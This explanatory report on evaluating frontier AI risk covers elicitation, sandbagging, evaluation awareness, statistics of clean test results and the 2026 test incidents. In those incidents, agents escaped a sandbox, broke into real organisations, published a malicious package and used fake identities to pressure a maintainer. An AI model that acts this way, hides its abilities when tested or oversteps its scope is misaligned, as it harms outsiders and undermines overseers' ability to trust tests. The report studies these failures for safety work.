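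METR also wants testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Another team can check this later by trying to improve it. When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation with this method, and it called its recommendations informed guesses.

The pass rate can't replace such a check because, as *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out, the rate alone doesn't show whether engineers could get the model to solve more tasks, or how much each extra hour of their work would add. Independent testers may also look harder for capabilities than a developer whose product would be delayed by a bad result. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* argued in 2024 that outside evaluations can give a fuller picture of a model's capabilities than developers' own evaluations.

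### Weak effort, sandbagging and evaluation awareness

An AI model that can write attack software may still score zero on a test of that skill, for any of three reasons, each with a different remedy. The testers may have made too little effort, for example by using a harness that lost part of the instructions. The model may be sandbagging, which means performing below its ability, either because someone designed it to or as a strategy of its own. Or it may have recognised the test, which testers call evaluation awareness, and become more cautious than it would be with a real user.

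More effort, such as a better harness or a larger budget, usually helps with the first problem and should raise the score. If a new team raises it easily, the earlier team probably didn't try hard enough.

A model that is sandbagging isn't using the ability it already has, so a bigger budget may not help. The developer can be the cause. METR mentions the worry that somebody might adjust a model to fail an evaluation's particular tasks while it keeps most of the underlying skill. Active elicitation makes this harder, because testers who fine-tune the model and vary the tasks may recover what it was hiding. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published a study that used an auditing game, an exercise in finding deliberately hidden behaviour, to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

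Evaluation awareness doesn't necessarily lower a capability score, because a model that recognises a test might try just as hard, or harder. Awareness is a bigger problem for tests of propensity. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the result is little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Awareness and sandbagging can occur together, because a model has to recognise tests to hold back only during them.

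In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. This suggests that awareness can grow quickly during training, but one experimental run can't show how common it is in released models.

Agents can also find out a lot about where they are. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on an experiment with an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a closed-off test environment. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was. The experiment shows that an agent can recognise a tester, but it doesn't show that the agent will behave differently as a result.

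Testers often rely on a model's written reasoning to tell whether it has recognised a test. NAAIMES advises them to report any mention of the test and discuss how it might have affected the result. It also warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this unspoken awareness is an open research problem.

It is harder to show that a model's awareness of being tested has spoiled a particular assessment. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 of the 80 scenarios where it doesn't mention a test and in none of the 20 where it does. Awareness might have prevented some misbehaviour, but at a rate of 2 in 80, there is about a 60% chance of seeing none in 20 scenarios anyway. The model may also have noticed the test in the least realistic scenarios, which might have produced less misbehaviour even if it hadn't noticed. An assessor couldn't conclude from these results either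 that awareness had changed the model's behaviour or that it hadn't.

### How much a negative result should reassure an official

A negative result, meaning that a test finds no dangerous capability, is more reassuring if the test would usually detect the capability when it exists and if the capability was unlikely to begin with.

Suppose officials think before a test that there is a 30% chance that an AI model has some dangerous capability. The test catches 70% of capable models, and it gives a false alarm for 5% of models that lack the capability. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 would be capable, and the test would miss 90 of them. It would correctly clear 665 of the other 700. The chance that a model with a negative result is capable is therefore

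90 ÷ (90 + 665) = 12%

If better elicitation lets the test catch 95% of capable models, it misses only 15 of the 300:

15 ÷ (15 + 665) = 2%

A government that would accept a 5% chance of releasing a capable model should accept the second negative result but not the first. The two test reports might differ only in the section on elicitation.

The starting estimate matters too. If officials had put the chance at 60%, perhaps because a similar model already had the capability, a negative result would lower it to 32% with the weaker test and 7% with the stronger one. If poor elicitation meant that the test caught only 5% of capable models, equal to its false-alarm rate, a negative result would leave the original estimate unchanged.

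Repeating the weaker test could help if the two tests' errors are independent. If each test catches 70% of capable models, two negative results reduce the chance that the model is capable from 30% to about 4%. But if both tests use the same inadequate harness, they will tend to miss the same models. In the worst case, the second test adds no information, and the chance stays at 12%, the same as after one negative result.

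Positive results are also uncertain. With the weaker test, about 14% of models that tested positive would lack the capability. The 5% false alarm rate assumes that testers remove most false successes, which takes work. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

The hardest number to obtain is the share of capable models that a test catches. METR suggests trying the whole testing procedure on a password-locked model, which researchers have trained to hide a skill unless the instructions contain a certain password. Because the researchers know the model has the skill, they can see whether the testers find it.

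Even a good record on such models leaves a lot of doubt. If testers found the hidden skill in 19 of 20 locked models, the exact 95% confidence interval for their success rate would run from about 75% to almost 100%. If the true rate were 75%, a negative result would still leave a 10% chance that the model is capable, given the same 30% starting estimate. Models that researchers lock on purpose may also be easier or harder to unlock than models that hide a skill for other reasons.

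*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate. Barnett and Thiergart think many of these assumptions can't yet be justified well. For the calculation above, a developer would have to explain why it believed its test caught 95% of capable models instead of 70%, and it might have to admit that it didn't know. The calculation also covers only the capability being tested, so it leaves out dangers for which no test exists.

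### Whose effort testers should match

Everyone agrees that testers should make a serious effort to find out what a model can do. They disagree about whether to match what a realistic attacker could do or to find the most anyone could get out of the model.

The argument for testing what a realistic attacker could achieve starts from the risk model. If the scenario involves an amateur fraudster, a score that took ten engineers two months to achieve would exaggerate the risk. A government might then delay a useful product because of an ability that no such fraudster could reach. AISI therefore uses elicitation to represent attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computers.

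A test team may also be able to match the attackers it stands in for. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* considers a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists who act alone. The team probably outnumbers all such terrorists combined, and its members are probably more skilled. If the team can't get dangerous help from the model, the terrorists probably can't either. The open-source community as a whole is stronger than the team and may publish better methods later. But the team can use those methods too, so it should stay competitive with the terrorists if it keeps testing.

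One reason for testers to make the best possible effort is that attackers are hard to predict and don't have to work alone. METR points out that a widely available model will have many users trying many approaches. If one of them finds a method that works and publishes it, the others can copy it. Thieves or dishonest employees might also obtain the model and fine-tune it, which an ordinary customer may be unable to do. The best effort today can also predict what ordinary users will do later, because computing gets cheaper and good harnesses spread.

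AISI's costs suggest that even a poor attacker could afford a large token budget, which weakens a common argument for small tests. At 50 million tokens, an attempt at one of the hacking tasks in AISI's March 2026 study cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The poorest attacker in the cyber risk models described earlier has up to $1,000, enough for about 100 attempts at the average price. A test that stopped at 2.5 million tokens would underestimate even that attacker. Testers bear most of the expense because they have to repeat many tasks many times.

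Nobody can prove that an effort to elicit a model's abilities was the best possible, because someone may always think of a better method. A rule that required the best possible effort would leave developers unsure when they had complied, so any rule has to treat some finite amount of work as enough.

How much effort testers make to draw out a model's abilities should depend partly on whether the developer can reverse the release. If a model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can watch for new methods, test the model again and withdraw it if necessary. It is then defensible for testers to match the effort of realistic attackers, plus a generous margin, provided that someone does the later tests and the model is well protected against theft. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. Testers then have to consider anyone who will use the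 model in the coming years, with whatever tools exist by that time, so they should get as close to the best possible effort as they can.

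## Capabilities and dangers nobody has tested for

Better elicitation helps only with capabilities that somebody has decided to test. Evaluators may know that a capability exists but not how strong it is. An AI model may do something so rarely that a small test misses it. Or the risk model may leave out a route to harm, so nobody looks for it.

These kinds of ignorance affect an estimate differently. Not knowing the level of a capability widens the estimate's range, and a better test can narrow it again. In the invented extortion example, criminals who reached valuable data had a 0.45 chance of locking it, and the expected loss with AI was £27 million a year. If that chance could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6, the expected loss would range from £18 million to £36 million a year.

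Risk estimates tend to wrongly put the rate of rare behaviour at zero. Suppose an AI agent does 10 million office jobs a year and destroys files worth £20,000 in one job out of every 50,000. It would cause 200 accidents and £4 million of damage a year. A test of 1,000 jobs has a 98% chance of showing no accidents, in which case a modeller who used the observed rate would estimate the loss at zero.

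A missing route is the hardest of these problems to notice because it doesn't change the estimate. The range around £27 million allows only for errors in the steps the modeller listed. More data on those steps would narrow the range and make the total look more trustworthy, no matter how much harm an unlisted route was causing.

### What a trend can support

When testers can measure a capability but expect it to grow, they often extend its past trend. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, tracks the best models' time horizons on hacking tasks, at an 80% success rate. AISI estimated in November 2025 that these horizons were doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then "substantially exceeded both" trends.

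The revision matters more the further ahead an official looks. AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at 16 minutes. From there, a doubling time of 8 months gives about 45 minutes after one year and 2 hours after two, while a doubling time of 4.7 months gives about 94 minutes and 9 hours.

AISI checked whether the 4.7-month figure depended on any single model by leaving each one out in turn. The result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but the next two models performed well above the curve. The check showed that the estimate described past models consistently, which is much easier than predicting the next one. The choice of starting date also affects the estimate. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the research firm Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024.

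The measurements are weakest for the longest tasks. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test showed that it had a long time horizon but couldn't measure the length.

An official can reasonably use such a trend to decide how soon to test again, or to plan for a range of growth rates. But as AISI says, the trend can't show the date when a model will cross a particular threshold. It also covers only tasks like those in the test. For example, nobody could have predicted from hacking scores that an agent would invent fake identities to deceive a programmer, as one did in July 2026.

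AISI also forecast the result of a single test, and the forecast was wrong. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than its earlier ones. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished.

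The network was easier to break into than AISI had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. But AISI had been raising its forecasts throughout 2026, and progress still exceeded them, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news report. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by advising organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, Engadget reports.

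### The rule of three

If a test shows no examples of some behaviour, a simple calculation gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible. Suppose the behaviour occurs in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

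When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The statistical rule of three estimates how common an event could be even if it never occurs in testing. If it never occurs in 100 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 runs, that limit falls to about 0.3%. The rule assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the use that officials care about. If the 1,000 runs are really 100 tasks repeated ten times, and each task nearly always ends the same way, the limit is closer to 3%.

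A review by Anthropic shows how rare a serious event can be. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. In three incidents, a model got into the systems of a real organisation. That is one incident in about 47,000 runs, and at that rate a test of 1,000 runs has about a 2% chance of showing one:

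1 − (1 − 1/47,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02

Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 runs and found three incidents, a rate of about one in 47,000. At that rate, testers would need about 141,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one incident. The rate is uncertain because it is based on only three incidents, and its 95% interval runs from about one in 230,000 to one in 16,000.

The three incidents involved six runs, four of them in the same scenario. Counting runs instead of incidents would double the rate and raise the chance of seeing such a run in a 1,000-run test to about 4%. The lower figure, based on incidents, is probably a better guide to a new test with different scenarios, because when one run of a faulty scenario goes wrong, others often do too.

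The rate also combines the chance that the network was open by mistake with the chance that the model then attacked something outside it. If, for example, only 1,000 of the 141,006 runs had had an open connection, the six runs would mean that a model with access attacked a real organisation 0.6% of the time, about 140 times the overall rate.

### Why AISI's rate was so much higher

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test of seven models in late July 2026. In 10 of the 122 runs (8%), an agent took actions against real people or organisations that the testers had not authorised. AISI did far fewer runs than Anthropic, and its rate was thousands of times higher. The two rates measure different things, though, so the gap does not mean that AISI's agents were that much more dangerous.

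| | Anthropic's review | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| What counted | Getting into a real organisation's systems | Any unauthorised action against real people or organisations, including failed ones |
| Internet access | Open by mistake in some runs | Open on purpose |
| What the testers told the agent | That it had no internet access | Nothing specific against using the internet for attacks |
| Tasks | A large collection of cyber tests | One challenge on two simulated networks, with instructions that sometimes seemed to leave no permitted solution |
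| Models | Claude models only | Seven models from several generations of tests or developers |

The 8% is also an average over models whose observed rates differed widely. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, accounted for 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol for 35. AISI's counts imply that nine of the ten runs with an unauthorised action were Mythos 5's, a rate of 21%, and one was Sol's, a rate of 3%. The other five models had none in 44 runs, but by the rule of three their combined rate could still be as high as about 7%.

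Even the 21% is hard to interpret, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions AISI recorded belonged to a single sustained effort, so they are weaker evidence of how often this happens than 19 separate cases would be.

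### When the tests did the damage

A cyber evaluation can create risk as well as provide evidence about it. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Anthropic began its own review two days later.

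In the most damaging incident Anthropic found, Claude Opus 4.7 was attacking a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. The model got into the real company's database and extracted credentials. In another incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model attacked a third organisation but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

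AISI's agents did less harm. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agent.

Three publications on AI risk do not clearly cover this path. Murray and colleagues' nine cyber scenarios, from 2025, all begin with a human attacker. Bengio and colleagues discuss loss of control, but mostly as a possible result of future systems. Ziosi and colleagues advise risk planners to look beyond intended uses to foreseeable misuse, but running a test in good faith is not misuse.

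People had already considered some of the steps by which a test could harm an outsider. In March 2026 AISI published SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). It would have been relevant to the Hugging Face breach, but not to AISI's own incident, in which no agent escaped. AISI had also weighed the risk of giving agents internet access and accepted it for earlier models. None of these documents combines the steps into an analysis of how a test could harm an outsider, how often, and how badly. Developers or governments may have had a private one, though Anthropic's account makes that seem unlikely in its case. Anthropic wrote that a test range full of fictional companies can look low-risk because nothing inside it is real, and that it now has to change how it models such threats.

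Developers have since begun to treat a model's own unauthorised actions as a route to severe harm. OpenAI lists them alongside malicious users in its explanation of the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, and it considers this risk during development as well as in the period before release.

### Turning a surprise into a percentage

Once an incident has revealed a way for a model to cause harm, testers can recreate the conditions and count how often a model does it. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that AISI did this before GPT-6 Astra's release. AISI gave models a security test in a simulation with no connection to live systems, and switched off the filters meant to block attacks. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people install, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%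 of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

These percentages are consistent with 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs of each model. If GPT-5.5 also had 48 runs, then by the rule of three its true rate could be as high as about 6%, the same rate AISI observed for Sol. The evidence that Astra differs from the older models is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the two older models differ from each other.

Modellers now have a figure where they previously had none, but it comes from one particular set-up. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, and sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval. Replying "no" might have lowered the rate. When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to listed, local parts of the simulation, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. AISI's main reservation is that the model may have noticed it was in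 a simulation, a form of evaluation awareness.

OpenAI's own tests rank the two models the other way round, with Astra less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. One test, which OpenAI built after the Hugging Face breach, gives models a difficult or impossible task and measures whether they go beyond their assigned scope. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, Sol did so in 48.2% of cases and Astra in none. Astra may behave well on that kind of task and badly in AISI's simulation. A modeller who had seen only one of these tests would have been wrong about which model was safer in the other.

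To estimate yearly harm, the modeller would also need to know how often agents get a hard task with that much freedom, how often the attack would succeed against real maintainers, and how much damage it would do. The simulation provides none of these figures, but it shows which ones are needed.

### Whether no evidence of danger is evidence of safety

People who want to release an AI model often point out that nobody has seen it do anything dangerous. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

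1. If the model were dangerous, tests or early use would probably have produced some sign of it.
2. Somebody would have noticed the sign.
3. Nobody has noticed one.
4. The model, its tools and its surroundings will stay much as they were when people looked.

If all four are true, officials can reasonably conclude that the model is probably safe. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a model attacks outsiders in 1% of its runs, and otherwise never does. A model that attacks at that rate would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000 runs without an attack, so if a test of that length finds none, officials can practically rule out that possibility.

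The same test provides almost no evidence if the suspected behaviour happens once in 47,000 runs. A clean result then lowers the estimated probability that the model has the behaviour from 10% to 9.8%. If the test could never reveal the behaviour, the estimate stays at 10%. Officials therefore need separate evidence of how often the behaviour would occur and whether the test could trigger it before they conclude that testing would have revealed the danger.

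They also need to know that the test was hard enough. In September 2026, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the capabilities Irregular observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI later found that the same model broke into Zero Energy in every run it finished. These results don't contradict each other, because the targets were different and the router made AISI's easier. But Irregular reported only what it had observed, so a reader who took its finding as the limit of the model's ability would have been too confident.

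The assumption that somebody would notice has also failed. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April 2026, but Anthropic found them only in July, after it started looking, so for about three months anyone there could honestly have said they knew of no such breach. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

Reassuring test results can also go out of date. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that when AISI published its first report on AI trends in December 2025, none of the models it had tested had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AISI found "not yet evidence" of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously, though AISI also said that such behaviour needed tracking. Seven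 months later, different models running on AISI's own systems with open internet access were deceiving real people. AISI admitted that it had been too slow to revisit its earlier judgement about internet access.

A clean record deserves some weight. Anthropic's review makes it very unlikely that its models were breaking into real organisations in, say, one test run out of a thousand. But a week after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

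### Safety margins

A developer or government that uses a safety margin acts before a measurement reaches the level it considers dangerous. OpenAI did this in August 2026, when it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cyber capability. OpenAI paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security controls. It later concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level.

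The right margin depends partly on how fast the capability grows between tests. Suppose a government wants a safeguard in place before any model has a time horizon of 10 hours, and it tests every six months. If horizons double every 8 months, they grow by a factor of 1.7 between tests, so the safeguard should start at about 6 hours. If they double every 4.7 months, they grow by a factor of 2.4, and it should start at about 4 hours. A margin based on AISI's November 2025 estimate would have been too small within three months.

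Margins for different sources of error also multiply. As described earlier, a larger token budget raised the best models' time horizons on AISI's hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. If the government tests with the small budget and wants to allow for that sevenfold difference too, it has to require the safeguard at a measured time horizon of about 35 minutes. Many models with little dangerous ability would then need the safeguard, and their developers would object with some justification. Improving the test would often be less burdensome than using such a large margin.

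A safety margin on a hacking score, however large, would not have protected the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive, but containment stricter than the known risks required might have. AISI now says that evaluations should assume a capable model may try to act beyond its remit, and it has begun to require testers to justify internet access each time. Such a rule limits harm even when nobody has foreseen what the agent will try. It also makes tests somewhat less realistic, since real attackers have internet access.

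### Looking without a hypothesis

Most tests check whether a model can do a particular thing. In broad exploratory testing, evaluators give a model an open-ended task and look for anything unexpected. The Zero Energy test worked partly this way. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the test's builders planted no route to the target, so the models had to find their own and in doing so exposed the router fault, which AISI's review had missed.

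Exploration is the only one of these remedies that could find a new route before it causes harm. But nobody can say when it is finished, because there is no list of unknown routes. It also produces false leads. If reviewers check transcripts for 200 kinds of odd behaviour, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, there is an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. The summer's incidents showed that giving a capable agent an open-ended task can itself be dangerous, so exploration needs the containment described above. Help Net Security reports that, after its September simulation, AISI called searching for failures not seen in earlier models an urgent and open technical question.

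### Reporting near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Reports of near misses are useful because near misses are more common than disasters, and because other organisations can use the reports to check for the same problems. Anthropic says it started its review because of OpenAI's disclosure. It found all three of its incidents within a day of starting.

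Slow reporting also delays warnings that other evaluators could use. AISI's agents took their unauthorised actions between 25 and 28 July, a few days after OpenAI's disclosure and just before Anthropic published its findings on 30 July. If Anthropic had noticed and reported its first incident in April, AISI would have had about three months to reconsider open internet access and a much stronger reason to do so, though it might not have.

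On 4 August AISI and a second testing organisation both disclosed cases, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). These disclosures were voluntary, and an organisation with a product to sell has reasons to keep quiet. Public databases can't make up for missing disclosures by themselves. The OECD's incident monitor records hazards as well as harm, and its entry *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) covers a launch that had not yet hurt anyone. But the monitor relies on news coverage, so it would have had no record of Anthropic's incidents before Anthropic announced them.

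Reports are much more useful to a modeller if they include the number of runs the organisation checked. Three breaches in 141,006 runs would call for a very different response from three in 300. Anthropic and AISI both published their totals.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can also release a model to a few customers, watch what happens, and then give more customers access. OpenAI at first restricted GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations, according to the OECD entry.

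The rule of three shows how much expansion each stage can justify. If the first customers use a model n times without an accident, the accident rate could still be as high as 3/n. A next stage ten times as large could therefore bring up to about 30 accidents, and one twice as large could bring about 6. Going from 100,000 uses in the first stage to 10 million in the next could bring 300.

Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm each accident does. Thirty deleted files would be a nuisance that the developer can learn from, but thirty attacks on hospitals would be a disaster, and even one release of a dangerous pathogen would be too many. Small steps are therefore poor protection against the worst harms. The calculation also assumes that somebody would notice each accident and that later customers will use the model much as the first ones did. The second assumption may fail because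 the selected organisations may not include criminals.

Staged release would not have prevented the incidents of summer 2026, because they happened during tests. To get the same protection during testing, a developer would have to treat its own use of a model as the first stage, limiting the model's access and having someone watch the runs as they happen. In July, AISI's agents had open internet access and nobody was watching their runs live. AISI's security team caught them through general monitoring of network traffic, after the most serious attempts had already begun.

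## From test results to harm in the world

A test lacks external validity if its result doesn't hold in real use. For example, an AI agent that takes over a simulated company network could still fail against a real company, because the simulation may contain nobody who can refuse the agent. In July 2026 a software maintainer refused malicious code that an AI agent was trying to slip into a public project.

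A test score can overstate or understate how dangerous a system is. It can overstate the danger because real tasks often take manual skill and organisation, and somebody may notice what the attacker is doing. It can also understate the danger, because few tests let people work for months, return after every failure, and combine several AI models with ordinary software and help from other people, as real users can.

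Bengio and colleagues call the difference between test results and performance in real use an "evaluation gap". *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* summarises their finding that today's evaluation techniques often fail to predict how systems perform in the world. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports that they also found AI models less reliable on projects with many steps, on tasks that involve the physical world, and in unfamiliar languages and cultures. A benchmark of short questions in English would not reveal these weaknesses.

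The gap between test results and harm in the world varies in size and direction with the task and with who is using the system, so an official can't correct for it by taking the same number of points off every score. The best evidence comes from studies that measure something between the test result and the harm itself.

### Novices in a real laboratory

An AI model can outscore most virologists on written questions, as described earlier, but a novice still has to do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people eight weeks in a laboratory to find out how much AI would help (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

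An independent statistician randomly assigned the participants to two groups. One group, of 77 people, could use the internet and the leading mid-2025 AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other group, of 76, could use the internet but not AI. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models.

The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model reverse genetics, which means making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing an engineered virus that carries the gene for a fluorescent protein. The researchers gave a goal for each task but no instructions, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which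 group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Too few people succeeded to tell whether AI helped or hindered. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

The clearest sign of help was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about 6% of the time. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and chance would produce a gap at least that large 2.5% of the time. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks because it leaves out everyone who dropped out, so the two groups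 are not quite the ones that were drawn at random.

People with AI also got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the group without AI on 21 of them. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the early ones.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a hierarchical model of the kind described earlier. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this sort 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. For the three core tasks together, the estimated ratio was 1.32, although the AI group did slightly worse on them. So few people finished the core tasks that this estimate relies heavily on results from the individual tasks. The researchers chose the hierarchical model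 after seeing how few people succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

#### What the trial could have detected

The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. In a companion survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Both sets of figures were far too high, but both implied that AI would roughly double the rate, and the trial's interval for the ratio doesn't exclude a doubling.

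The trial by Hong and colleagues does not prove that AI gave novices no help, because it could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks (the number of people who succeed divided by the number who fail), the success rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 12%, and they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting that increase. If AI had tripled the odds, the success rate would have risen to about 17%, and the chance of detecting the increase would have been 73%.

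More than half of the novices in the internet group learned to grow cells without AI or a teacher. The researchers had expected this to be hard, because people traditionally learn sterile technique and how to judge cell health from a mentor. A risk modeller who had assumed that the need for this know-how would keep novices out would have to raise the estimated risk even for a world without AI.

### Why written plans and laboratory results differ

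AISI's December 2025 trends report found a much larger effect, with novices using AI almost five times as likely to write feasible protocols for viral recovery, which is also a way of making a virus from genetic material. The two results come from different kinds of study, and neither covers the whole path to a weapon.

| Evidence | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions on virology troubleshooting | An AI model outperformed 94% of experts | The novice |
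| AISI's study of written protocols | Novices with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible one | Carrying out the protocol |
| Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial | 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it completed the core; about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task | Obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, joining the steps into one project |

The difficulty of laboratory work does not by itself explain why a large advantage in planning would shrink in the lab. If one person in ten with a good plan could carry it out, with or without AI, a fivefold advantage in planning would still lead to a fivefold advantage in finished viruses, though both groups would produce fewer viruses than plans. Unless the trial missed a large effect, something must shrink the advantage between the plan and the finished virus.

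One possibility is that people without AI catch up. In an invented example, 10% of novices without AI have a workable plan after a day, compared with 48% of those with it. After eight weeks of searches, videos and failed attempts, the shares are 40% and 56%, so the advantage has fallen from almost 5 times to 1.4 times. Participants in both of Hong and colleagues' groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video may teach a hand movement better than a written answer does.

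A plan can also look feasible on paper but contain an error that shows up only in the laboratory. When participants had to choose DNA fragments, the AI models frequently gave them wrong sequences and reagents. Novices often couldn't spot these mistakes, though experts might have. The AI group asked for its first materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate.

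The participants may also have used the AI models badly. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a picture. Yet people who used AI more, or uploaded more pictures, did not do noticeably better at growing cells, so more use alone probably wouldn't have closed the gap. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped.

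#### Later models and determined attackers

Neither study can establish how much AI models help people by the end of 2026. Wrong DNA sequences held participants back, and Hong and colleagues note that newer biology tools make fewer such errors. People are also getting more practice with AI. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to mid-2025 models used by people with four hours of training, and the researchers warn against using their results as a worst case.

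The trial's participants worked under some limits that a real group would not face: they couldn't study the tasks at home, ask anyone for advice, or continue after eight weeks. But they also had a fully equipped laboratory and simplified versions of some tasks, which made the work easier. It is hard to say which differences matter more. The trial did not test whether a terrorist could buy equipment without attracting attention, and AI might help with that more or less than it helps with laboratory work.

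The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, helped fund the study and had a seat on its advisory board. Developers benefit when a study finds little uplift. But the researchers registered their main comparison in advance and judged samples blind, which makes it hard for a funder to influence the 5.2% and 6.6% results.

### A simulated company network

In cyber security, testers can replicate the real task more closely because real attacks also take place on computers. The UK AI Security Institute built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network.

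In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Since three attempts completed all 32 steps, the other seven must have averaged about 18.

The same model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, each of which tests one skill. No model could solve any of these puzzles before April 2025. The drop from 73% to 30% shows how much a score can fall when a model has to combine its skills, even on a network that no one is defending.

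In May a newer version of Mythos also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulation of an industrial control system that no model had completed before. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

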